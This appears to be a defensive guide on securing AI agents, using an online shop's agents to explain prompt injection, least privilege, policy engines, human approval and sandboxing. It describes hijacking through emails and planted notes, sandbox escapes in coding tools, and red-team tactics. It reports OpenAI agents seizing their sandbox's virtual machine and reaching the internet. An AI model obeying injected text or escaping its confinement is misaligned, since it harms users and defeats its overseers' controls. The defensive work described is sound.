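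Meta's rule differs from the trifecta mainly in the phrase "change state". An agent that can delete files but cannot send anything lacks the trifecta, yet a planted instruction could make it destroy the company's records. Meta's B is also broader, since it includes sensitive systems as well as private data. Willison welcomed both the addition and the rule, but objected that Meta's diagram marked combining untrusted input with state changes as "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without B should be able to change only systems that don't matter, such as those in an isolated sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

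Counting properties per session leaves another gap when an agent has memory. A note saved from a malicious web page could carry the attacker's text into a later session that can access company systems but not the web. To follow the rule properly, the company has to count the note as untrustworthy input, because otherwise each session counts as having only two of the properties.

Neither framework covers harm that starts without untrusted input. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only material from known authors. It satisfies the Rule of Two, but it could still take down the company's website while pursuing a badly worded task. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve. A company therefore needs to consider the worst mistake each agent could make as well as its exposure to outsiders.

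### How far the comparison with command and control goes

If the online shop's staff treat the support agent as a possible channel, they will assume that any email might contain instructions and watch what enters the agent as closely as what leaves it. They can record which message preceded each refund, so that they can trace a suspicious payment back to its source. They will also plan how to cut the agent off, including who can disconnect the mailbox, revoke the payment credentials and cancel scheduled jobs, and who will handle refunds in the meantime.

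The comparison is less useful for working out what has happened after something goes wrong. An intruder's program doesn't belong on the network, so defenders can remove it and block its server. The shop wants its support agent and expects its traffic, so an alert every time the agent contacted the payment provider would be worthless. Attackers also have less control over a hijacked agent than over malware, because malware runs the commands it receives and a model may ignore them. If the agent did something nobody had instructed it to do, a response team that began by looking for an attacker's server would waste time.

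### Service accounts, insiders and deputies

A service account is a login that belongs to a program, such as one that runs a nightly backup. Managing an agent as a service account gives it a named owner, a place in the company's inventory and a defined set of permissions. But a backup program does much the same thing every night, so its permissions and code show nearly everything it will do, whereas an agent with permission to pay refunds also decides which refunds to pay. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there. Security teams therefore have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

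Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compares AI models to employees with inside access. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) describes his October 10 essay, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era" ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Nadella wants companies to assume that a model could be compromised, control its access independently of the model, and keep records the model cannot alter. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop the model mid-task at any time. *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, in Financial Express, gives his reason: any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", whether or not it is malicious.

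Unlike the other comparisons here, the insider comparison covers both hijackings and uninstructed actions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies it to government agencies, using a definition under which an insider may cause harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The paper argues that misaligned models can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from that of human staff, and that existing insider-risk programmes have yet to adapt.

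But such programmes need to place tighter technical limits on an agent than on a person in the same job. The prospect of losing their jobs or facing prosecution helps restrain employees. Willison would let a trusted friend use a logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, and an AI system faces no such consequences.

A hijacked agent most closely resembles a confused deputy, the role the agent played in the health-check scenario. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a company that rented out computer time lost its billing records. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it stored usage statistics and the company kept its billing file. When one customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote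 it because it had no way to separate the customer's authority from its own.

Hardy's solution was to make each customer supply the authority to write to a file along with the file itself, so the compiler would never use its own permissions for a customer's output. David C doubts that a comparable fix exists for a language model and calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". The post instead recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading a customer's email, for instance, the support agent could look up that customer's orders but nobody else's. Unlike the other comparisons, this one gives the shop a specific permission to set, but it doesn't help when the agent oversteps without being tricked.

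### Whether the threat justifies the cost

Most known hijackings, including most of the cases on Willison's list, are demonstrations by researchers. The scans of the open web described earlier found few planted instructions, and most of those were crude. A small company could reasonably ask why it should pay to prevent attacks that hardly anyone has suffered.

David C answers with the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of those sites were protected. A decade of breaches followed before safer defaults made the attack rare. This history shows that an early period with few attacks is weak evidence of safety, though one precedent can't show that prompt injection will take the same course.

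Known cases may also understate the problem. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to see only an agent's final reply, and that its activity logs are often too long and complex to inspect effectively. A successful attack could easily go unnoticed. A vendor's fix for a flaw protects that vendor's product, but a company that connects its own mail, database and payment tools has built a combination that researchers may never have tested.

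The small number of real attacks is still a good reason to keep spending in proportion to the possible damage. Removing a tool that an agent doesn't need costs almost nothing, so the shop can do it without waiting for evidence. Paying a person to approve every action is expensive and makes sense only where a mistake would be serious.

Tight limits can also defeat the purpose of having an agent. Meta concedes that some desirable uses don't fit the Rule of Two well, such as background processes that cannot wait for a person. Developers are moving away from constant approval. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several subscription plans. In this mode, the software approves most actions without asking the user. Frequent approval requests can fail anyway, because people start clicking through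 them without reading.

Many effective limits don't involve a person. The shop could make its payment system send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Honest customers wouldn't notice, but a hijacker could no longer redirect the money. OpenAI's Atlas browser similarly has a logged-out mode, which lets the agent use websites without the user's credentials. David C suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is intolerable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies likewise favour starting with low-risk tasks.

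### Sorting three agents into tiers

Suppose the shop has two other agents. One summarises internal documents and has no outbound access. The other writes code for the website and has unrestricted internet access and a shell, which lets it run commands on its computer.

| Agent | Content from outsiders | Useful access | Way out | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | CVs, invoices and contracts among the files | Internal documents | None, if the output is plain text | Light |
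| Support agent | Every customer email | Customer records and refunds | Refunds and the staff chat | Moderate |
| Coding agent | Web pages, bug reports and downloaded code | Source code and any credentials on its computer | Anywhere on the internet | Strict |

The summariser has Meta's properties A and B but lacks C. As long as that stays true, the shop doesn't need to treat it as a command-and-control channel. To keep it true, the shop should display summaries as plain text, without images that load from outside addresses or links that staff can click. The summariser should open only documents that the employee using it is allowed to read. Employees should also check the original document before they act on a bank account number or a deadline in a summary.

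The support agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs approval or another reliable check. Its external actions are restricted enough that fixed limits can provide most of the protection. The payment system could automatically send refunds up to $100 to the original card and hold larger ones for a person to approve. If the agent can look up only the orders of the person who wrote in, a malicious email can't make it collect the whole customer list. The shop should move the agent to the strict tier before adding a tool for replying to customers, unless replies come from a fixed set of templates.

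Of its agents, the shop should treat the coding agent as a possible command-and-control channel from the agent's first day. It reads pages that anyone can publish, and its shell would let a hijacker install ordinary malware. It could also do the most damage even if nobody hijacked it. The shop should keep it on an isolated computer without credentials for the live website, let it reach only approved addresses, and have a monitor that can stop it.

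The shop could instead split the work between two agents, one that searches the web without access to private code or credentials and one that edits the code without internet access. This helps only if the shop controls what passes between them, because the first agent's notes could contain instructions from a malicious page. A person could review the notes, or the harness could accept only simple facts in a fixed format, such as a software library's version number. Even then, the editing agent should not move down to the light tier, because a mistake in the website's code could expose customer records even without an attacker.

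## Giving the agent its own identity and the fewest permissions

Having sorted its agents into tiers, the online shop can set their actual permissions. That takes six steps, in this order:

1. List every agent with its owner, model, tools and credentials.
2. Give each agent its own identity.
3. Derive its permissions from its task.
4. Issue credentials that expire quickly.
5. Check every tool call outside the model.
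6. Send consequential actions to a person.

The order matters because the shop can't restrict an agent that nobody has listed, and it can't write a rule for the support agent if that agent logs in as an employee.

### Listing the agents

The entry for the support agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Model and harness | Name and version of each |
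| Tools | 12, including record lookup, refunds and the staff chat |
| Credentials | One key to the customer system, valid for 90 days |
| Next review | In three months, or sooner if a tool changes |

Making the list can reveal problems. The support agent needs only three tools for its daily work, and it probably has the other nine because whoever connected it to the customer system left everything switched on. The owner should be someone who understands the work and has the authority to switch the agent off. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends a version-controlled registry that records each tool's permissions, the sensitivity of its data and when its review expires.

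Employees also set up agents without telling anyone. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* cites IBM research from 2025 in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned "shadow AI" paid $670,000 more per data breach on average. Shadow AI may not account for the whole difference, because companies that lose track of their AI may be careless in other ways.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

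An agent can act with its user's permissions or with its own. The document summariser should act with the permissions of the employee using it, so that it can read only what that employee may read. If it had its own access to every file, an intern could ask it to summarise the payroll, and it would be a confused deputy even without an attacker. Help Net Security reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend a rule for such cases. If a person can't retrieve a record through the normal application, an agent acting for that person shouldn't be able to either. They would apply the limit when the system retrieves the data, before any of it enters the model's input.

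The support agent has no such user. A customer's email starts it, perhaps in the middle of the night, and the customer has no account in the shop's internal systems, so the agent needs its own permissions.

Neither agent should use an employee's login. An employee's permissions cover a whole job, and the logs would name the employee for everything the agent did. Auth0, a company that sells identity software, calls this logging problem an "attribution gap" in *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026). If all three of the shop's agents shared one account, nobody could tell from the payment log which of them had issued a suspicious refund, and closing the account would stop all three. Auth0 recommends giving each agent its own ID and credentials, which a business can revoke without affecting any person. A NIST concept paper also addresses agent identity.

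For the summariser, the shop can combine the two approaches by giving the agent its own identity and delegating part of the employee's authority to it. The document store then allows a request only if both the employee and the agent have permission to make it, and the log records both.

### Delegated authorisation with OAuth 2.0

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. For the summariser, it works like this:

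1. The harness sends the employee to the company's login page, along with the agent's ID and the permissions it wants, called scopes. Here the only scope is reading documents.
2. The employee logs in and approves the request.
3. The login service issues a one-time code. The harness returns the code with proof of its own identity and receives an access token.
4. The harness attaches the token to each request, and the document store checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the action.

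The support agent has no employee to approve anything, so its harness skips the login page, proves its own identity and receives a token directly. But scopes are usually broad. A token that allows refunds may not limit their size or recipients, so the shop also needs to check individual tool calls.

### Workload identity with SPIFFE

A program often proves its identity with a stored secret, and anyone who copies the secret can pose as the program. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, relies on a check of the program itself. Identra's *What is SPIFFE?* and JumpCloud's *What is SPIFFE/SPIRE SVIDs for Agents?* describe the steps:

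1. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, checks evidence about the agent's program, such as which machine it runs on and whether its file matches the registered version.
2. If the evidence is right, SPIRE issues an identity document. By default, a certificate lasts an hour and a token five minutes.
3. The agent presents the document to another system, such as the customer database.
4. The database checks the signature and expiry date before accepting the connection.

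SPIFFE's documentation recommends certificates where possible, because someone who intercepts a token can reuse it. But the identity belongs to the program, and an email that hijacks the model doesn't change the program, so a hijacked support agent would still pass all these checks. The checks keep out impostors and make the logs more reliable, but only permissions can limit what the real agent does.

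### Deriving permissions from the task

Suppose each of the support agent's 12 tools offers five operations, and the shop has 50,000 customer records. If every operation works on every record, the number of operation-record pairs within the agent's reach is

12 × 5 × 50,000 = 3,000,000.

Handling one ticket takes four operations on one record: reading the customer's details, checking the order, paying the refund and posting the result. The agent therefore needs permission for four combinations of operation and record, but it has permission for three million.

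Cutting the operations from 60 to four would still leave 200,000 operation-record pairs if every record stayed open, while opening only one record would leave 60 pairs even with every operation allowed. Restricting the records therefore removes far more pairs, but the count treats all pairs as equally dangerous, and deleting a record is worse than reading a delivery date. The shop should restrict both. After the mail system verifies the sender's address, the harness should use it to choose the record, because a hijacked model could name any customer.

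*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, applies least privilege at five levels. For the support agent, the shop would decide which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, which customer and amount the call may name, how much of the record a tool returns, and what authority any sub-agent receives. A refund doesn't require the customer's date of birth, so the lookup tool can leave it out.

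Few organisations are this strict. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites another analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. The excess persists partly because the people who hold it never use most of it, but agents are more likely to use it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites tests in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure.

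*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. To find out whether a broken kettle came from a faulty batch, the support agent could export every kettle order or call a tool that returns only the number of complaints. If the shop considered only the first method, it would wrongly conclude that the task requires permission to export orders.

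A classifier can predict which permissions an agent needs for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, keeping 100 tasks for the final test. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure that came from granting every permission. Adding a small language model as the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

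But 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep that below 10%, and no tested setting met the standard. The exposure figure also counts every permission removed as an improvement, including those the task required. The classifier reads a description of the task, so if the shop used the customer's email as the support agent's task description, a stranger could write one that called for more access. It would be safer to define a few kinds of ticket and fix the permissions for each.

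### Credentials that expire

The support agent's key to the customer system lasts 90 days. A credential issued for each ticket could last 15 minutes, which would leave a thief 1/8,640 of the time to use it. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains that short lifetimes help because an attacker can't reuse a stolen key after it expires. Auth0 suggests also limiting the credential to the job, such as with a 15-minute token that can query only one dataset and return only totals.

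Credential expiry protects much less against hijacking, because a malicious email takes effect while the credential is valid, and the next email would start a new ticket with a new credential. The ticket's credential must therefore also be limited to one customer and a few operations. Where the harness stores credentials also matters, because an attacker can use a stolen one until it expires.

### How a policy engine decides a refund

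A policy engine is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. Cedar, a policy language from AWS, can express the shop's refund limits in two rules, here with simplified names:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"support-agent",
        action == Action::"issue_refund",
        resource)
when { context.amount <= 100 };

forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"issue_refund",
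        resource)
unless { context.card == context.original_card };
```

The `permit` rule lets the support agent issue refunds of up to $100. The `forbid` rule stops anyone from sending a refund to a card other than the one that paid for the order. When the model produces a refund call, the harness sends the engine the agent's identity, the action and its details. The harness must look up the original card itself, because a hijacked model could supply a false one.

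According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine refuses a call if any `forbid` rule matches. If none does, it allows the call when at least one `permit` rule matches. If no rule matches, it refuses the call.

| Request from the support agent | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $40 to the original card | Allow | The `permit` rule matches and the `forbid` rule doesn't |
| $40 to a different card | Refuse | The `forbid` rule overrides the `permit` rule |
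| $500 to the original card | Refuse | No `permit` rule covers the amount |
| Export the customer list | Refuse | No rule mentions exports |

When a refund above $100 is refused, the harness can ask a person to approve it. Another `permit` rule could then allow the refund once the approval system has recorded that approval.

Fixed rules apply exactly as written, including any mistakes. AWS's own example is meant to allow refunds of $500 or less, but its rule allows only amounts below $500, so the engine would reject a refund of exactly $500. Cedar also evaluates each request using only the information supplied with it, so a hundred refunds of $40 would all pass unless the harness supplied a running total or another system limited the rate.

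Open Policy Agent, an open-source alternative, works in much the same way. The harness sends it a structured description of the request and receives a decision, but whoever writes the rules has to include the default refusal explicitly.

Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse, Johnson and their co-authors consider refusing tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents. This works even when the model misbehaves or an attacker has planted instructions. It also works from the first day, while the same guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning detection rules. AWS has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells a service that runs Cedar rules.

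Independent evidence supports it, however. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models a list of permitted tools and told them to use only those. Up to 37% of adversarial attempts still got through. A proxy, a program placed between the model and its tools, reduced the figure to zero by hiding unauthorised tools and checking each call. That result follows from the design, provided the tool list is trustworthy and the signing key is secure.

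### What checking each call achieves and costs

Real tasks need more than two rules, and researchers have tested several ways to write them. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learned more. A separate logic program checked whether each revision would widen the agent's permissions. Progent applied narrower rules automatically but required approval for wider ones, so a planted instruction could not add a permission without it. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, and in the main tests the researchers granted it automatically every time to imitate a careless user.

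In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked each call just before it ran, taking into account the source of the information behind it. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) built two systems that let an agent read freely but make only the changes in a reference solution for its task. Liu, like Shi's team, used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions.

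| Study | Effect on attacks | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo (39.9% without Progent) and 3.9% on a second benchmark (70.3% without it) | Completion roughly unchanged |
| Li and colleagues | Lowest or joint lowest success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons | Completion at most three percentage points lower on eight benchmarks |
| Liu | Both systems blocked every call aimed at an attacker's goal, ten in all | GPT-6.1 Sol completed 16 or 17 of 24 tasks, down from 19 |

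Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Progent on the second benchmark used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Handwritten rules stopped those attacks too. The shop's support agent does the same few jobs every day, so its owner can write the rules by hand instead of relying on a model to generate them.

Liu's result shows how strict rules can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The rules apparently stopped GPT-6.1 Sol from doing some legitimate work, though with only 24 tasks the drop could be due to chance. They provided no measurable benefit for that model, which never attempted any of the planted actions. Many of the refused changes used a different meeting time, title or channel name from the reference solution. When Liu replayed the recorded calls, 97% of the refused changes differed from the reference in substance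 and not just in format, and looser rules would have let four real attacks through.

Checking tool calls adds little delay. In Liu's tests, a tool call took 0.39 milliseconds without checks and at most 0.57 with them, while the model typically took 4.6 seconds per request.

### Asking a person, and why people say yes

Some actions are too serious for an agent to take on its own, even within its rules. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, writes that an agent reconciling invoices may read financial records and propose corrections. But changing a supplier's bank details or paying an invoice should require separate authorisation, even if the agent concludes that doing so would resolve a discrepancy. OWASP's principle of least agency likewise limits how freely an agent may use its access.

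The approval request should reach the approver outside the agent's chat, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive explanation. Auth0 describes sending a notification to the approver's phone while the action is on hold, and showing a plain risk summary that the AI did not write.

Even then, people may say yes out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

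Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with that reviewer. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline within a session suggests that repetition makes people less careful. The reviewer is a model and missed 11% of the commands, so it can supplement fixed rules but not replace them.

Letting people write their own permission rules may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and when the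 assistant then asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time. These approval rates are not strictly comparable because the groups did not see exactly the same prompts, but the group with its own rules also blocked fewer excessive actions overall.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the effect clear, for instance by showing a command without saying which files it would change.

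The shop should therefore ask for approval rarely and describe the outcome in plain words. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people seem to exercise judgement when the question is worth their attention. If only refunds above $100 need approval, the approver has time to read the order, the amount and the customer's refund history.

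### Permissions that accumulate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight coding agents and found that some kept a user's approval for later tasks or sessions. Such an agent could later apply a once-reasonable approval to a malicious project. In 508 benchmark cases, these kept approvals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the model. In tests of three commercial or open-source coding agents, the average increase was 24.9 points.

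The products also differed in what they stored after a user approved a command. OpenCode stored the exact command, while Gemini CLI stored only the basic command, which could cover many different actions. A company can check this before buying a coding agent.

Users also create standing permissions deliberately. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. They may have done so more from fatigue with prompts than from trust in the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

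The shop can make each approval cover one exact action and expire when the task ends. At each review, the owner can compare the agent's permissions with its logs and remove any it hasn't used. This might remove a permission for a rare but necessary job. The owner can restore it when someone needs it.

### Harmless actions that combine

A series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. When the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, a policy engine that checks each call separately would allow it, because the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

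Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, one agent did something forbidden in 5.0% of runs, down from 43.3%.

They also tested what human approvers need to see, with 80 volunteers in four groups. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%, and those who saw a summary of the combined effect approved 24.2%. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. More information also slowed people down, from about 16 seconds per decision with the ordinary prompt to 33 with the summary, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

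Tracking data can also block legitimate work. Liu added a system that recorded what an agent had read and restricted where it could write afterwards. The system stopped a leak that checks on individual calls had missed, but it also blocked the agent from writing an unrelated meeting summary because the agent had read a calendar. For the support agent, a simpler precaution would be to keep outsiders out of the staff chat, so that a post containing a customer's address stays inside the company.

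### Sub-agents with too much authority

Combinations of permissions can also span several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent without access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. Reviewing only the agent's own permissions would miss this, so the inventory should also record which other agents each one can instruct.

Suppose the shop adds a finance agent that can pay suppliers, and the support agent can send it messages. Auth0 warns that a powerful agent may trust a request simply because it comes from inside the company. A malicious customer email could then lead to a supplier payment that the support agent could not make itself. The finance agent's policy engine has to check whether the support agent may request that payment. Verifying the sender's identity wouldn't help, because the message does come from the support agent.

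When an agent creates a sub-agent for part of its task, the sub-agent should receive a new credential with only the permissions that part requires. A sub-agent that looks up orders for the support agent doesn't need the refund tool. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* does not defend against a sub-agent that holds broader permissions than the agent that called it, so the shop has to set this limit when it issues the credential.

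Shi's team tested Progent on a system with a coordinator and six specialised agents for jobs such as banking, email and web browsing. A single set of rules for all the agents stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without them. Sharing rules suited this test because every agent worked for the same user. The researchers suggest separate rules where agents have different users or very different permissions, as the shop's support and finance agents would.

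Refusing a harmful call doesn't have to stop the rest of the work. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) compared 24 pairs of runs in which several agents passed information along before the last one acted. Blocking turned 12 failures into successes, while nine tasks succeeded and three failed either way. In one of those 12, the agent had to create a lunch event, and blocking only the prohibited call left the event in place. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, at least for this task, because the benchmark marks it as failed if the agent adds anything besides the expected event and its invitation.

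## Confining the agent's code and network traffic

A policy engine checks each tool call, but some tool calls start other programs. When the online shop's coding agent asks to test the website, the engine can allow or refuse the request, but it can't control which files the test program opens or which websites it contacts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) therefore recommends having the operating system enforce limits on every program the agent starts.

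### What NVIDIA's testers found

In the six months to July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. Most were connected to a chat service. The testers gave agents false explanations for harmful requests, used several conversations to lead them towards disclosing information, or hid harmful effects in routine work. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes four failures that recurred whichever harness the agent used.

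The most common problem was a lack of access control on the agent itself. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so one employee could use another's access. The testers could often copy the credentials and use them elsewhere. NVIDIA recommends that an agent respond only to named users and have only the permissions of the person asking. The shop can do this for its document summariser, but the support agent has to accept email from strangers, so it depends more on the other remedies.

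NVIDIA considers tools that run arbitrary code the most damaging weakness. Restricting these tools to a list of acceptable commands or having a second model review each command offers limited protection, because ordinary development commands, such as those that install a package, can run any code the package contains. An agent without a command line can still run code by writing to a file that another program later executes. NVIDIA advises companies to avoid command-line tools where possible and otherwise to isolate them, allowing only a short list of commands and preventing anything in the workspace from running.

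Without egress control, the testers could send data out and connect directly to the agent's computer. Strict egress control forced them to do everything by talking to the agent and to start again when it began refusing, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

The fourth failure was leaving secrets in plain text. The testers found credentials in code repositories, command histories and environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts. Egress control didn't fully protect them, because agents disclosed some secrets in the chat. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets out of both the agent's computer and the model's input.

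NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each failure occurred, so its findings can't show how common these weaknesses are. It also develops OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends. However, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar controls, including isolation, detailed access rules and strict filtering of traffic in both directions.

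### How a sandbox limits a program

For the shop's coding agent, a sandbox based on the limits described in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) could work like this:

1. The harness starts the agent's command inside the sandbox, without administrator rights.
2. The operating system makes the project folder writable and a few necessary system files readable. It hides the rest of the disk.
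3. It gives the command a separate list of running programs, so the command can't interfere with others, and limits its use of memory and processor time.
4. It removes direct network access and leaves one route, to a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each destination.
5. It applies the same limits to every further program that the command starts.
6. When the task ends, the harness deletes the sandbox, including any code or credentials left behind.

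Limits on file access alone can't keep the agent from leaking the shop's source code, because it needs to read that code to do its job. *SideKernel* (2026) therefore distinguishes the sandbox's boundary with its host computer, which protects the rest of the computer, from its boundary with the outside network, which protects the data inside the sandbox and other people's systems.

A sandbox can also reduce how many approvals people have to give. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox that allowed changes within the project folder and blocked network access by default.

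Many sandboxes are containers, which have their own view of files, programs and network connections but share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel could therefore let code escape the container. gVisor reduces this risk by handling most kernel requests in place of the host's kernel. A virtual machine is more strongly isolated because it has its own kernel, although Anthropic warns that its security still depends on the software that runs it. The overhead can be small. Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of additional memory.

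Even a virtual machine may not contain an agent. During the July incident, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox. OpenAI's network controls initially stopped the second agent from reaching the internet, but it then reached it by exploiting an internal software package service that it was allowed to use. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk code.

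*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the controls in a second virtual machine that handles all of the agent's network and storage traffic. Hardware isolates the two machines from each other, so taking over the agent's machine would not by itself give control of the other. The researchers built and evaluated this design on a development board.

### Trusted software outside the sandbox

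A sandboxed agent can cause harm without escaping if a program outside the sandbox acts on what the agent writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways past the boundaries of four coding products: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe. In one, the agent changed a program file in the project folder, and a code editor extension ran it with the user's full access.

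The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring these handoffs. But the flaws were real, and vendors fixed five of the seven. Google downgraded the other two, both in Antigravity, because it considered them hard to exploit.

A test of only the agent's own program would have missed these problems. The shop's tests therefore have to cover every program that acts on the agent's output, such as the code editor and the server that builds the website. If the build server holds the password for the live website and follows build instructions that the agent can edit, the agent effectively has access to the live website. The shop could run the build in a separate sandbox without that password and have a person release the result.

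NVIDIA also recommends blocking agents from changing their own configuration files, even with a user's approval. Buyers should ask which parts of a product run outside its sandbox. For example, the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* restricts shell commands and the programs they start, but Claude Code's file tools, connections to other tools and automatic scripts still run directly on the host. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine restricts them too.

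### Letting an agent use a key it cannot read

A secrets manager stores credentials and releases them only to approved programs. This is safer than keeping a key in a file, but a hijacked agent could still copy the key if the manager released it to a program the agent controls. A credential-injecting proxy avoids this:

1. The harness gives the agent a placeholder instead of the key.
2. The agent sends a request containing the placeholder.
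3. A proxy outside the sandbox checks whether its rules allow that request.
4. If they do, the proxy gets the real key from the secrets manager, inserts it and forwards the request.
5. The proxy records the request and returns the answer.

Docker's sandboxes use this method for model providers' keys. fnox, a tool for managing secrets, can also limit where and how an agent uses a key. Its documentation gives the example of a GitHub key that works only for certain kinds of request to one organisation's repositories.

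Keeping the key away from the agent matters because a model may hand it over when the request looks legitimate. InfoQ describes an Anthropic test in which a phishing message led an employee to tell Claude Code to collect cloud credentials and send them outside the company. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. With only placeholders, the agent would have had no working credentials to send.

A hijacked agent can still misuse a key through the proxy, so the proxy needs rules about which actions to allow. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that checks code changes before attaching the real credential, for example by confirming that the agent is sending them to the permitted branch.

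The main drawback of using a proxy to insert keys is that it has to decrypt each encrypted web request first, so the company must install and maintain a certificate that the agent's software trusts. The proxy can then read everything that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target. The shop can avoid this for the support agent by running the refund tool as a separate program that holds the payment key and receives only the order and the amount from the model.

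### Refusing traffic by default

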